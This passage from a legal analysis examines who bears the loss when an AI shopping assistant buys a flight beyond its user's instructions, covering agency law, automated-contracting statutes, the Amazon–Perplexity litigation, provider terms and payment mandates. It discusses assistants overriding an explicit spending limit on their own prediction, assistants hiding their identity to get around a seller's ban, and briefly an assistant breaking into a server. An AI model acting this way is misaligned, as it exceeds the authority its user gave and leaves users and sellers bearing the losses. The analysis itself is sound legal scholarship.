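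The results on unrequested actions make version (a) harder for a provider to defend. All ten of Pochampally's models became much less willing to act when the user had asked for something narrower, so a provider could hardly argue that software can't tell "find" from "book". The provider might reply that models often miss this difference while carrying out a task, but that is a reason to add a check before payment.

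The argument is even stronger in version (c). The three models that received explicit rules followed them almost perfectly, and a limit of 300 euros is very explicit. An assistant that spends 340 euros anyway has either failed at something current models can usually do or put its own prediction above Ana's instruction. Neither would make its belief reasonable, even if it was right that she would have paid the extra 40 euros.

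## If the prediction was wrong, is the principal bound to the third party?

Ana notices a 340-euro charge on her card and writes to the airline that she had told her assistant to stay under 300. If so, the assistant had no actual authority to buy the ticket. But the airline never saw her instruction, has stopped offering the seat to anyone else, and already has her money. She needs to know whether the airline has to refund her.

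The basic rule favours Ana, because an agent who exceeds its authority doesn't bind the principal. UNIDROIT's *Authority of Agents* gives the example of an agent who is authorised to buy a certain quantity of grain up to a certain price, but buys more, at a higher price. The contract doesn't bind the principal, and it doesn't take effect between the agent and the seller either. The example comes from the principles for international commercial contracts drafted by UNIDROIT, an intergovernmental body that writes model rules of private law. Those principles wouldn't govern Ana's ticket, since she isn't trading as a business, but many legal systems have similar rules.

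The airline has several ways around the basic rule.

### What did Ana show the airline?

The most important doctrine is apparent authority. Under section 2.03 of the Restatement, it applies only if something Ana said or did led the airline to reasonably believe the assistant could act for her. UNIDROIT has nearly the same rule and bases it on good faith and the ban on inconsistent behaviour. In one of its examples, a branch manager without the authority to do so hires a construction company to redecorate the branch. The manager's company has to honour the contract because branch managers can normally make such decisions.

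AI delegates don't yet have a settled role like that. Some people use them only to compare fares, and others let them buy. The airline therefore can't infer much from seeing software act for Ana, and needs to point to her own conduct.

Suppose she linked the assistant to her airline account and pressed "Allow" when the airline's page asked, "Allow this assistant to search and book for you?" That is a manifestation to the airline that covers booking. Her private limit of 300 euros wouldn't help her, just as the art collector's secret limit didn't help him against the auction house. If the page had let her set a spending limit and she had entered 300, the airline would have the figure in its records and couldn't reasonably believe that the assistant was authorized to spend 340.

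The airline's position is weaker if it relied only on the provider's claim to be acting for Ana. An agent can't create apparent authority just by claiming to have authority. The law firm FBT Gibbons points out that a platform may stand between the user and the merchant, so the merchant sees a request from a recognised AI delegate but not the user's instructions. The merchant relies on signals such as a valid login, an approved payment and a history of purchases. These may show that the account is genuine without showing that Ana agreed to this ticket. The airline could still argue that she chose the provider and let it speak for her.

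Apparent authority is the same in all four versions of the example, even though actual authority differs. Whether she told the assistant "Find me a flight", set a limit or said nothing, the airline saw the same login, card and order.

The answer depends on the purchase. If the assistant ordered thirty non-refundable seats on one flight for a single traveller, the airline would have reason to doubt that she wanted them, but it would have no such reason with one seat at 340 euros. UNIDROIT also considers whether the principal has accepted unauthorised deals before. If a finance chief has repeatedly exceeded his authority in deals with a bank and the board has let him, the bank can hold the company to the next one. Three earlier tickets that Ana used without complaint would help the airline in the same way.

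If Ana withdraws permission, notice has to reach the airline too. Under UNIDROIT's rules, the end or later restriction of an agent's authority takes effect against a third party only if the third party knew or ought to have known of it. In one example, a company advertises its manager's authority in a local newspaper, and a notice in the same newspaper is enough to withdraw it. If Ana pressed "Allow" on the airline's website in March and tells the assistant in June that it may only search, she should also change the setting there.

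#### When the airline thinks it is dealing with Ana

Many assistants open a browser and log in as the user. Apparent authority fits these cases badly because it depends on the third party's belief about an agent's authority, and the airline has no such belief when it thinks it is dealing with Ana herself.

UNIDROIT's rule for undisclosed agency doesn't fit either. Under that rule, if an art dealer buys a painting for a client without mentioning the client, the contract is ordinarily between the dealer and the artist. But Ana's assistant named her as the buyer, and software couldn't be a party to the contract anyway. The airline would have to argue that the purchase counts as Ana's own act, that her account terms make her responsible for whatever happens under her login, or that estoppel applies.

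### Estoppel

Under section 2.05 of the Restatement, estoppel can make Ana liable even if she never told the airline, in words or by conduct, that the assistant could act for her. The airline must show that it justifiably changed its position to its detriment because it believed the purchase was for her. It must also show that she intentionally or carelessly caused this belief, or that she knew about it and didn't take reasonable steps to correct it.

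Estoppel is harder to prove than apparent authority in one respect, because the airline must show detriment. If Ana complains within an hour and the flight leaves in three weeks, the airline can put the seat back on sale and will struggle to show any. If she complains on the morning of departure, the seat may go unsold.

Carelessness is harder to judge. Giving a stored card to an assistant she wanted only for searching might look careless, but less so if the provider's set-up screens required a card before it would work. Ignoring a purchase she knows about is a clearer case. If she sees the booking on Monday, realises the airline is holding the seat for her and waits until the day of the flight to object, she could have prevented the loss with one email.

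### Approval after the purchase

Ana can also become bound by ratifying the contract. Under section 4.01 of the Restatement, her conduct is enough if it justifies a reasonable assumption that she accepts the purchase. She has to know the material facts, including the price, the dates and the fact that she can't get a refund.

Paying for an unauthorized purchase is often enough to ratify it. In one of UNIDROIT's examples, an agent buys goods for more than the principal allowed, and the principal pays the seller's bill by bank transfer without objecting. This ratifies the purchase even if the principal says nothing to the agent or the seller. Ana's case is different because the assistant charged her card before she knew about the ticket. She hasn't decided to pay, so the payment isn't evidence of her wishes.

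The airline will probably send an automatic email saying "Your trip to Lisbon is confirmed." If Ana doesn't open it, she doesn't know about the purchase and so can't approve it. An assistant with access to her inbox may read the email and file it before she sees it. The assistant's knowledge shouldn't count as hers in deciding whether she ratified the purchase. Otherwise, the assistant could exceed her limit and then supply the knowledge needed to ratify its own purchase.

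If she does read the email, it may still leave out something material, for instance by giving the destination and date but putting the fare conditions behind a link. But section 4.06 protects people who lack material facts only if they don't know that they are missing something. If she suspects that the ticket is non-refundable and chooses her seat without checking, she has taken that risk.

Silence after a complete and clear notice is the hardest case to decide. One day of silence means little, but two weeks of it could justify assuming that Ana accepts the ticket if a reasonable person would have objected and the airline is turning other passengers away. Choosing a seat, checking in or asking to change the date would be much stronger evidence, because Ana would be treating the ticket as hers.

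Ratification covers the whole contract. Ana can't keep the outbound flight and reject the return, or keep the seat and offer 300 euros for it. UNIDROIT treats a partial ratification as a proposal to change the contract, which the seller may refuse.

Without a time limit, Ana could wait to see how fares moved before deciding whether to ratify an unauthorised purchase. If the fare rose to 500 euros, she could approve the 340-euro ticket, and if it fell to 180, she could reject it and buy again. UNIDROIT lets the third party set a reasonable deadline, after which she can no longer ratify. A third party that had no reason to know about the lack of authority may also withdraw before she ratifies. These powers aren't much use to an airline that doesn't know the booking needs her approval until she complains.

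### Statutes on automated contracts

Legislators dealt with contracts made by software long before AI delegates existed. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act (UETA) is a 1999 model statute that nearly every American state has adopted. It uses the term "electronic agent" for a program that acts without review by an individual, but treats the program as a tool of the person who uses it.

Under section 14, two such programs can form a contract even if no individual knew what they were doing or reviewed the terms. So Ana can't avoid the contract merely because no human agreed to the ticket. Section 9 attributes an electronic record to a person if it was her act, which under the official comment includes the acts of her electronic agent. The airline can use Ana's login to help prove that the act was hers. The record's legal effect depends on the context and other law, so section 9 doesn't expressly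 rule out an argument about authority, but the comment's description of the program as a tool makes that argument harder.

Section 10 lets an individual who makes a mistake while dealing with another party's program undo the transaction if the program gave no chance to prevent or correct the mistake. The individual must also notify the other party promptly, return what he or she received and not have benefited from it. This would help Ana if she typed "11" instead of "1" for the number of passengers and the website sold her the tickets without a page for checking them. It probably doesn't help with the Lisbon ticket, because the mistake in dealing with the airline was her assistant's rather than her own, and the airline's website may well have given the assistant a chance to correct it on a summary page.

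The drafters assumed that one party would be a person at a screen. Section 10 therefore gives more protection to a person who mistypes than to one whose software mispredicts, even though neither wanted the purchase.

#### Actions the user didn't expect

The UNCITRAL Model Law on Automated Contracting (2024) attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another method. It doesn't excuse the user just because the result was unexpected. UNCITRAL is the United Nations body for international trade law, and its model laws have no force until a country adopts them.

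Article 8 makes an exception. The other party can't rely on the action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or could reasonably be expected to have known, that the user didn't expect it.

Ana could reasonably expect the assistant to obey her 300-euro limit, so she has a good case on the first condition. She would probably fail on the second, because the airline could not tell from a 340-euro fare that she had set a lower limit. The result would be different if the assistant had sent the limit with its order, or if it had paid 34,000 euros for an economy seat.

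Predicted consent makes the first condition harder to satisfy. Suppose the provider clearly tells Ana that the assistant buys whenever it is 92% sure, and how often such purchases turn out to be unwanted. She could then have expected mistakes of this kind, even if she didn't expect this particular one. That disclosure could weaken her case against the airline.

The European Law Institute, an association of lawyers and scholars, has written guiding principles and model rules on digital assistants for consumer contracts. These also start by attributing the assistant's actions to the consumer, who keeps the protection of consumer law when software does the buying. The institute wants consumers to be able to control their assistants and switch them off. EU law gives people 14 days to withdraw from many online purchases, but that right doesn't cover plane tickets, so it doesn't help Ana.

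### Whose knowledge counts when two programs make the deal?

Several of these rules depend on what the third party knew or should have known. If the airline's booking system sold the ticket to Ana's assistant, no employee knew about the sale.

The Singapore Court of Appeal faced a similar problem in *Quoine v B2C2* (2020). Quoine ran a cryptocurrency exchange, and B2C2 traded on it with an automated program. In April 2017, a fault at Quoine left the exchange with almost no orders. B2C2's program sold ether for about 10 bitcoin each, roughly 250 times the market price. The buyers were traders whose positions the exchange's software was closing. Quoine reversed the trades the next day, and B2C2 sued.

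Quoine argued that the contracts were void because the buyers had made a mistake about the price and B2C2 knew it. Since only programs had taken part in the trades, the court had to decide whose knowledge to examine. The majority asked whether the programmer who wrote B2C2's software had known or foreseen, at any time between writing it and the trades, that it would sell at such prices only to mistaken buyers. He hadn't, so the trades stood. Lord Mance disagreed. He would have asked what a reasonable trader would have thought on learning of the trades, and such a trader would have seen at once that something had gone badly wrong.

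Under the majority's approach, Ana would rarely prove that the airline knew about her limit, because the people who wrote its booking software never thought about her. Lord Mance's question would help her if the fare were 34,000 euros, but not if it were 340.

B2C2's program was deterministic (the same input always gave the same output), so it made some sense to judge its conduct by what the programmer had in mind. Language models don't work like that. If the airline sells through its own AI delegate, and Ana's assistant writes in the chat that its user wants to pay at most 300 euros, no programmer foresaw that message, but the airline's system has received it. It would be odd if the airline could take orders through software and then deny having notice of messages from customers' software. A court could reach a fairer result by asking what the airline ought to have known from its own records.

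### Where the choice between tool and agent changes the answer

If the assistant is treated as a tool, Ana may have to pay for all its errors, while treating it like an agent protects her mainly against sellers who knew or should have known the limits on its authority. In an ordinary online sale the seller has no such knowledge, so Ana may well have to pay for the Lisbon ticket under either approach.

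Treating the assistant as a tool or as an agent makes more difference when the principal has had no dealings with the seller. Suppose the assistant sees the conference in her calendar, opens an account with an airline she has never used and pays with the card she stored with the provider. If the assistant is treated as a tool, she is the buyer. If it is treated as an agent, it had no authority, and she has given the airline no reason to believe it did. The airline might try estoppel, but it would have to show that she was careless to store her card with the provider.

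They also differ when the seller knows the limit. An airline that reads "maximum 300 euros" and charges 340 can't rely on apparent authority. On the tool view, Ana would have to argue that the airline knowingly took advantage of a mistake.

Agency rules can even let Ana undo a purchase she authorised. Under UNIDROIT's rules, a principal may undo a contract if the agent had a conflict of interest and the third party knew or ought to have known about it. An airline that pays Ana's provider a secret commission for steering users towards its flights knows about the conflict. Ana would lose this right if she knew or ought to have known about the commission, or if the provider told her and she didn't object within a reasonable time.

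The agent approach seems better in these cases because it gives Ana a reason to tell sellers her limits and gives sellers a reason to read them. But if Ana isn't bound, the seller can't recover anything from software. Under UNIDROIT, an agent who lacked authority is liable for the profit the third party would have made, unless the third party knew or ought to have known that the agent lacked authority. If the provider is the agent and the airline resells the 340-euro seat for 290, the airline could claim 50 euros from the provider.

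Ana may never argue this with the airline, because she can ask her bank to reverse the payment (a chargeback). FBT Gibbons notes that merchants' systems for fighting chargebacks look for stolen cards and hijacked accounts. Here the card and account are genuine, and the complaint is that the AI delegate exceeded its authority. A merchant can prove that the payment was valid and still have no answer to that complaint. The bank's decision would determine who holds the money for now, but not necessarily whether Ana owes it.

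### When the user agrees and the seller doesn't

The opposite problem arises when Ana wants the assistant to buy something and the seller refuses to deal with the assistant. In November 2025 Amazon sued Perplexity, whose Comet browser includes an assistant that can shop for its users. Amazon had told Perplexity that Perplexity's AI products weren't allowed in the store. Amazon could have blocked the assistant if it had identified itself to the website, but Perplexity chose not to have it do so.

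Amazon relied on the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and a similar California law. In March 2026 a district court ordered Perplexity to keep the assistant off Amazon's site while the case continued. The court found strong evidence that Perplexity entered customers' accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon".

The Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, cancelled that order on 4 August 2026. Judge Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI*, wrote that Amazon was unlikely to show that Perplexity had "accessed" Amazon's computers. Comet runs on the user's computer. The assistant sends screenshots to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions from them, but those servers don't communicate directly with Amazon's. So the user accesses the site, with the assistant's help. The statute punishes "whoever"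 gains access without authorization, and the court held that the assistant is a tool, not a person.

The court also worried that if Perplexity were breaking into Amazon's computers, its customers might be guilty of helping it. The court doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to criminal charges for shopping with an assistant.

Smith limited this ruling to computer access on the facts presented, so it doesn't establish that a user has bought whatever their AI delegate buys. Who entered a website is a different question from who agreed to a price. Smith also expressly left open whether Perplexity could be liable for the assistant's actions in other contexts, such as tort. The court left room for a different answer on access if new facts showed that Perplexity controlled the assistant more closely.

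In August, Amazon asked the full Ninth Circuit to reconsider, calling the tool "uniquely reckless", as Konnath (2026) reports in *Amazon Wants Full 9th Circ. To Rethink Block On Perplexity AI*. The court refused on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026). Eleven days later, Amazon filed an amended complaint that accused Perplexity of misleading the appeals court. At a hearing in November, the district judge indicated that at least one claim about tinkering by Perplexity's employees might be viable, as Eslinger (2026) reports in *Perplexity Fights Uphill To Avoid Amazon Suit Over AI Tool*. The judge then dismissed part of the amended case but let the claims about the assistant on iPhones and iPads proceed, according to Eslinger (2026) in *Amazon's iOS Claims Against Perplexity Clear Dismissal Bid*. That ruling doesn't decide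 whether those claims will succeed.

The appeals court had noted that Amazon could still control access through its terms of service, and in September 2026 Amazon did so by blocking Muse, Meta's new AI assistant. People who sent Muse to the store saw a message that access by an unauthorised AI agent "violates Amazon's Conditions of Use, to which our customers have agreed" (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon complained that Muse doesn't identify itself and appears to store customers' login details. Meta says Muse can use passwords without seeing them.

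Amazon also has commercial reasons to object, since personalised advertisements don't influence software the way they influence people. AdExchanger's *Amazon Muses On A New Agentic Shopping Policy; Google Offers Some Transparency* cites a Fortune report that the two companies are discussing a deal, and that the talks depend on search results and advertising.

Ana's consent can't replace the seller's. If she has accepted airline terms that ban AI delegates, using one may break her own contract with the airline, even if she told it exactly which ticket to buy. An assistant that hides what it is to get around the ban can also make her position worse when it buys the wrong ticket, because an airline that thinks it is dealing with Ana has no reason to ask what the assistant is allowed to spend.

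## Who bears the loss between the user and the provider?

Suppose Ana told her assistant to book a flight under 300 euros, it booked one for 340, and the airline can keep the money. She asks the assistant's provider to compensate her. A human travel agent who ignored the same limit could owe her anywhere from nothing to the full ticket price, depending on what she would have done otherwise.

### What a human agent would owe

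Section 8.09 of the Restatement requires an agent to stay within actual authority, and its wording makes no exception for an agent who honestly expected the principal to approve. An agent who breaches this duty ordinarily has to put the principal in the position she would have been in if the agent had obeyed.

Ana's loss depends on which flights were on sale. If she could have flown for 290 euros, the mistake cost her 50. If the cheapest flight was 340 euros, an agent that followed her instructions would have bought nothing, and she can claim up to 340 euros if she would rather have stayed at home than pay that price. If she takes the flight, 40 euros is the more natural figure, because she had been willing to spend 300.

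She may also have stopped wanting to go to Lisbon without telling the agent. If a 290-euro flight was available, an agent that followed her instructions would have bought it, and she would have had to pay for a trip she no longer wanted. In that case, the agent's mistake still cost her only 50 euros.

If she would gladly have paid 340, she may have lost nothing. A correct prediction can therefore reduce what the agent owes, even though it gave the agent no authority. But the agent would need better evidence than its own estimate of what she would have paid.

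Taking the flight doesn't necessarily end Ana's claim against the agent. Ham (2026), in *Breach of Warranty of Authority*, notes that under section 4.02 of the Restatement, ratification doesn't protect an agent from a principal who ratified only to avoid a loss. Ana could use the seat to avoid wasting 340 euros and still ask the agent for the extra 40.

#### Swiss and German law

Under article 397(2) of the Swiss Code of Obligations, *Compliance with instructions* (1911), an agent who harms the client by departing from instructions in a way the law doesn't permit has performed the mandate only if the agent accepts liability for the resulting loss. If Ana still wants to travel, an agent who pays her the extra 40 euros can treat the mandate as performed. If she would have refused the trip at that price, her loss could be all 340 euros, and an offer of 40 wouldn't be enough.

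The German Civil Code's rules on management without mandate (*Agency without specific authorisation*) fit version (d) best. In version (c), Ana would normally claim for breach of contract, but a court might apply these rules if it treated the purchase as outside the mandate.

Under section 678, an intervener who takes on a matter against the principal's real or presumed will, and should have realised this, must pay for the resulting damage even if he otherwise acted carefully. An agent who knows about Ana's 300-euro limit has good reason to realise that she doesn't want to spend 340. He could therefore owe her the full price, even if he found the best fare on the market.

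Under sections 683 and 684, an intervener can recover his expenses if his act matched the principal's interest and her real or presumed will, or if she ratifies it. Otherwise he can claim only the value of what she gained. If a human agent had paid the 340 euros for the ticket himself and Ana used it, she might owe him about 300 euros, and he would bear the other 40. If she stayed at home, she would have gained nothing, and he would bear the full cost.

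An intervener can also lose money through a reasonable mistake. Suppose that in version (d), a human assistant buys the ticket with his own money and has no reason to think Ana would object, but she has already paid to attend the conference online. He isn't liable under section 678, but he can't recover the ticket's price under section 683 because the ticket doesn't serve her interest.

Under Section 680, people who try to avert a danger threatening the principal are liable only for intent and gross negligence. This protects a neighbour who damages a pipe while trying to stop a flood, but missing a cheap flight is hardly a danger of that kind. Section 682 also limits the liability of interveners who lack the capacity to make contracts, such as young children. Software lacks that capacity too, but the provider shouldn't benefit from the rule because it can make contracts itself.

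#### What the agent owes the seller

If the contract doesn't bind Ana, a human agent may have to compensate the airline. Under section 6.10 of the Restatement, someone who makes a contract for another person implicitly promises the third party that he has the power to bind that person. Ham describes liability for breaking this warranty of authority as strict, so an honest mistake is no defence.

The airline could claim its lost profit and, if it had sued Ana unsuccessfully, the costs of that lawsuit. Those costs could easily exceed the price of one ticket. The Guam Code Annotated's *Breach Warranty of Authority* limits the claim for lost profit to what the third party could have "recovered and collected from the principal". If Ana were bankrupt, the airline might get little more than its legal costs.

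If apparent authority binds Ana, the agent hasn't broken the warranty, because he had the power to bind her. The airline keeps her money, and she can claim from the agent. So a human agent who ignores her limit may have to pay whether or not she is bound.

An agent can avoid the warranty by telling the third party that he doesn't give one. According to Ham, the agent also avoids it if the third party actually knows that he lacks authority, but not if the third party only should have known. An AI delegate could give such notice by telling the airline that it can't confirm its user's agreement to the price. The airline might then ask Ana to confirm, which would prevent the dispute.

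### The provider's terms

A human agent who pays for the ticket himself has to ask Ana to reimburse him, and she can refuse to pay the last 40 euros. The assistant pays with her card, so she has to ask for the money back, and she can only ask the provider, which will probably rely on its terms.

OpenAI's *Service terms* (2026), updated on 13 November, make users responsible for what "dots and related agentic features" do and for any transactions made on their behalf. Users must also set appropriate limits, give purchase guidance, monitor their accounts and promptly report errors to their bank or payment provider. The section on these features has no exception for a feature that ignores a user's limit. Ana could argue that a 340-euro purchase wasn't made on her behalf because she had ruled it out, but OpenAI could reply that the assistant was still booking the flight she had asked for.

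Under the American version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025), users are responsible for all "Actions" the service takes for them. They accept that an action may not "operate as you intended" and use the service at their own risk. Anthropic also tells them not to rely on actions without independently confirming their accuracy. That advice is sensible for a draft email, but checking a non-refundable ticket after the assistant has bought it doesn't prevent the loss.

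Business customers face similar terms. The *Agent Platform Terms of Use* of Circle, a payments company, make customers responsible for everything their AI delegates do or fail to do on its platform. According to Dickinson Wright's *It Wasn't Me, It Was My AI Agent* (2026), the updated commercial terms of an unnamed major AI provider make the customer "solely responsible" for the AI's mistakes.

These terms are contracts between the provider and its customer. The airline isn't a party to them and ordinarily couldn't use them to show that Ana had authorised the ticket.

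#### What the European versions add

European users get more protection under OpenAI's *Europe Terms of Use*. The company promises reasonable skill and care, and it accepts responsibility for loss that it causes by breaking the terms or that was reasonably foreseeable when the user agreed to them. If an assistant ignores price limits, the cost to its users is easily foreseeable.

This contract also includes the service terms that make Ana responsible for transactions. One reading is that they make her responsible to the airline but leave OpenAI responsible to her for its own carelessness. OpenAI could still argue that she failed to supervise the purchase.

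The European version of Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) keeps the clause on actions but leaves users' statutory rights intact and lets them sue in their local courts. It limits Anthropic's total liability to 100 euros or the user's last six months of fees, whichever is greater, except where the law forbids such a limit. If Ana pays 20 euros a month, the limit is 120 euros. That would cover the extra 40 euros, but if she wanted no ticket at all, she would bear the other 220 euros of the loss.

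### Consumer law

A company can't rely on every term a consumer clicks through. Under the EU's Unfair Contract Terms Directive of 1993, a term the consumer didn't negotiate isn't binding if, contrary to good faith, it creates a significant imbalance to her detriment. The directive's examples include terms that inappropriately limit a consumer's rights when a business performs badly. Ana could argue that a clause making her pay for purchases that exceed her own spending limit is unfair. The provider could more easily defend a clause making her responsible for purchases she had actually requested.

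EU law also requires a digital service to match its contract and be fit for its purpose. If an assistant is advertised as respecting spending limits but exceeds them, Ana can ask the provider to fix it. She may also be able to get a price reduction or end the contract. But these rules cover the service she bought from the provider, and national law determines whether she can also recover the price of the ticket.

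U.S. courts can refuse to enforce grossly unfair terms under the doctrine of unconscionability. Future of Privacy Forum's *From Chatbot to Checkout* suggests that disclaimers placing all responsibility on the user may be unconscionable. It adds that companies can't use their terms to remove the UETA right to undo a mistaken automated purchase. But even if that right covered Ana's ticket, it would only undo the sale, not make the provider compensate her.

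British guidance is stricter about software that businesses use to deal with customers. The Competition and Markets Authority's *Complying with consumer law when using AI agents* (2026) tells businesses that they are responsible if an AI agent they use does something illegal. Lewis Silkin's *Agentic AI and consumer law* (2026) explains that this applies even if another company designed or supplied the agent. The guidance isn't about a consumer's own assistant, but Ana's provider is also a business dealing with a customer. If its assistant wrongly told her that the ticket was refundable, the same reasoning would make the provider responsible for misleading her.

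### Asking the bank for the money

OpenAI's terms direct users to their bank when something goes wrong, but American payment law may not help Ana. Regulation E covers debit card payments and other electronic transfers from consumers' bank accounts. It limits consumers' losses from unauthorised transfers, often to $50 if they report a lost or stolen card within two business days.

The regulation's definition of an unauthorised transfer excludes transfers by someone to whom the consumer gave the card or other means of access, unless she has told the bank that this person may no longer use it. According to the official commentary, for example, a consumer who lets a relative or co-worker use her card is fully liable if that person spends more than she allowed.

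If the provider is the person Ana gave her card to, the exclusion probably applies. If the assistant is only her tool, she made the payment herself, so it wasn't unauthorised. Telling the bank to stop accepting the provider's payments would protect her only from later purchases.

The Truth in Lending Act generally limits a credit cardholder's liability for unauthorised use to $50. Use is unauthorised if the person using the card had no "actual, implied, or apparent authority" and the cardholder received no benefit. Agency law therefore helps decide whether the cardholder is protected. A cardholder who had linked the assistant to her airline account in a way that gave it apparent authority would probably have to pay.

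Under the EU's second Payment Services Directive, from 2015, a payment is authorised only if the payer consented in the form agreed with her bank. The bank must normally refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day. A record that someone used her card doesn't by itself prove that she authorised the payment.

This is better for Ana, but her private limit of 300 euros isn't part of her agreement with the bank. If the assistant paid in a way she had set up with the bank, the bank can argue that she consented in the agreed form. If she broke the bank's rules by giving the assistant her security details, the bank may accuse her of gross negligence, which can leave her with the entire loss.

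European banks must also often ask the customer to confirm an online payment, for example in a banking app. If the app showed Ana the airline's name and the price of 340 euros, and she pressed "approve", she actually consented to the payment, even though her assistant hadn't asked her.

### Negligence and defective products

Ana could also argue that the provider was negligent. Aaron Rieke, a former Federal Trade Commission official, explains in *Panel* (Keith, 2026) that negligence generally requires a duty of care, a failure to take reasonable precautions, and a legally recognised injury caused by that failure. If the provider's own tests had shown that the assistant often exceeded spending limits, the results would help her prove that the provider failed to take reasonable precautions.

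Ana may find it harder to establish an injury, because courts often refuse damages in negligence for purely financial losses. Her contract with the provider is usually a better basis for a claim, particularly if the provider promised to take reasonable care.

Product liability has the same difficulty. Dickinson Wright reports that in 2025, in *Garcia*, a federal court in Florida let product liability claims against the chatbot company Character Technologies go forward. But that case was about a teenager's death, not an unwanted purchase. The EU's new Product Liability Directive expressly covers software and applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It provides compensation for injuries, damaged property and destroyed personal data, but not for an unwanted ticket. It could help Ana if a defective assistant deleted her family photographs because it predicted that she no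 longer needed them.

The AI LEAD Act, a 2025 US Senate bill, would class AI systems as products under federal law, according to FedScoop's *Bipartisan Senate bill would establish path for AI harm lawsuits*. Senator Mark Warner's draft AI Agent Act is more relevant to Ana because it would require AI delegates to act in the user's best interest. According to a summary quoted in CBS News' *Consumers need protection from AI agents, lawmaker says*, the draft calls for "fiduciary-like" behaviour from delegates with access to a user's email, shopping accounts and credit cards.

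The AI Agent Accountability Act, which Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy announced on 1 October 2026, is mainly about hacking. MeriTalk's *Hawley, Murphy Introduce Bipartisan Bill to Hold AI Agents Liable for Hacking* explains that it would cover operators who knowingly run an AI delegate that recklessly causes hacking damage. Developers would be liable if they knew or had reason to know of its hacking abilities and failed to build in reasonable safeguards. On 9 November, Dickinson Wright was still discussing what would happen if the bill passed. The bill could apply to the case of the assistant that broke into a server to book Alice's class, but it wouldn't help Ana with her ticket.

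### Should the provider pay for every wrong prediction?

At a Senate hearing the day before he announced the bill, Hawley argued that AI developers should pay for harm from faulty products as other manufacturers do (Krishnan, 2026, *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After ‘Rogue AI’ Incident*). For AI delegates, a strict version of this rule would make the provider pay for any harm caused when a delegate acted on a wrong prediction, however careful the provider had been.

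The provider can bear the risk more easily than Ana can. Unwanted tickets would cost the provider an average of 27.20 euros per purchase made at a score of 92%. It could charge users for this, make the assistant more accurate, or have the assistant ask before buying. Ana either loses nothing or loses 340 euros, and she can't change the score at which the assistant buys. Under strict liability, she wouldn't have to find out what went wrong inside the model.

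But to show that the prediction was wrong, someone has to establish what Ana would have said before the purchase. If the fare drops to 180 euros the next day, or she falls ill, she has a reason to claim that she would have refused. Compensating her would then amount to free cancellation insurance, paid for by other users. The provider might also protect itself by asking so many questions that users stopped reading them.

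This objection is much weaker when the assistant breaks a clear instruction. If the records show a limit of 300 euros and a purchase at 340, nobody needs to reconstruct Ana's wishes to see that the assistant exceeded its instructions. Her wishes may still affect how much she can recover.

#### The case for requiring fault

A fault standard would make the provider pay only if it had failed to take reasonable care. Ana chose to use the assistant and benefits when it finds a good fare. She also knows her own wishes and can state them. Dalley argues in *A Theory of Agency Law* that people who choose to act through agents should bear the foreseeable costs along with the benefits. On this reasoning, someone who asks for "a reasonable price" accepts some risk of disagreeing about what is reasonable.

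The same reasoning can count against the provider, which also chooses to do business through software and profits from it. Rasmusen (2004) writes that the most interesting problems in agency law arise when the principal and the third party must share a loss, either because the agent can't pay or because it would be inefficient to make the agent bear the risk. Ana's software can't pay but its provider usually can, so whether the provider should bear the risk depends largely on how cheaply it can prevent mistakes.

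A well-known American test of negligence, Judge Learned Hand's formula, compares the cost of a precaution with the expected loss it would prevent. The earlier numbers for version (b) can be used to test whether the assistant should have asked Ana first. The cost of asking includes both the interruption and the chance of losing a fare she wants:

| Situation | Expected loss that asking prevents | Cost of asking | Was it careless not to ask? |
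|---|---|---|---|
| Ana can answer within minutes | 27.2 | 3.1 | Yes |
| Ana is on a night flight and few seats are left | 27.2 | 40.6 | No |
| Ana can cancel for 20 euros | 1.6 | 3.1 | No |

The values are in euros, and the table assumes that Ana reads the question. When she can answer quickly, she could win even under a fault standard, because a question costing about 3 euros would have avoided an expected loss of 27 euros. In the other two situations, the provider would still have to pay for an unwanted ticket under strict liability, but Ana would bear the loss under a fault standard.

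A fault standard helps Ana only if she can prove these facts, and the provider holds the records. Cheong and colleagues propose a presumption against the party that controls the evidence, which would help her.

Using both standards is probably better. The provider would be strictly liable when the assistant exceeded Ana's limit, as in version (c), or bought without any instruction to buy, as in versions (a) and (d). A human agent would also find these purchases the hardest to defend. In version (b), Ana left the price to the assistant, so she would bear the loss unless the provider had failed to take reasonable care.

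## Can consent be recorded so that less has to be predicted?

If Ana had specified in advance what her assistant could buy, it would have had less to predict and she would have had less to dispute afterwards. She could have done this in several ways, which leave different kinds of evidence.

The simplest record of consent is a standing rule. For each kind of action, the user chooses "do it automatically", "ask me first" or "never". If Ana had chosen "ask me first" for purchases, the record would show that the assistant had no authority to buy the Lisbon ticket without asking her, however high it estimated the chance that she would agree.

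Ana could also set a spending limit, but how well it protects her depends on what enforces it. In *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, South, Marro and colleagues (2025) describe a user who puts her card details into the conversation and tells the AI delegate to keep to a budget. That limit works only if the model follows it and nobody tricks the model into ignoring it. They would rather have a booking service store the card and enforce the limit. In either case, Ana could prove that she had set the limit.

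### Signed mandates and delegation tokens

Some payment schemes have the user sign a record of what the delegate may buy. *Provable Authority* (2026) describes Google's Agent Payments Protocol, where these records are called mandates (not the civil-law contracts of the same name). A hash, a short code computed from the transaction details, ties the mandate to them. If Ana signed for a 290-euro refundable ticket and the assistant ordered the 340-euro non-refundable one, the codes wouldn't match.

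Ana's signature on a particular ticket is express consent, but the assistant still has to show her the ticket and ask. If she instead signs conditions in advance, such as "Lisbon, 14 November, under 300 euros", the mandate proves only that she agreed to those conditions, and the assistant still has to choose the flight.

Visa's Trusted Agent Protocol lets merchants check the identity of an AI delegate, and a protocol from OpenAI and the payments company Stripe standardises checkout. An identity check can keep out impostors but, like a valid login, it doesn't show what Ana allowed the delegate to do.

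A genuine mandate can also cause trouble if someone uses it twice, so Lan and colleagues, whom *Provable Authority* cites, add a check that lets each mandate work only once. The paper's own protocol controls total spending. Suppose Ana allows 400 euros per purchase and 500 euros a month, and the assistant starts two 340-euro bookings at the same moment. Each is within both limits, but together they cost 680 euros, which is over the monthly limit. The protocol reserves part of the monthly allowance for one booking before it decides on the other, so the second would fail.

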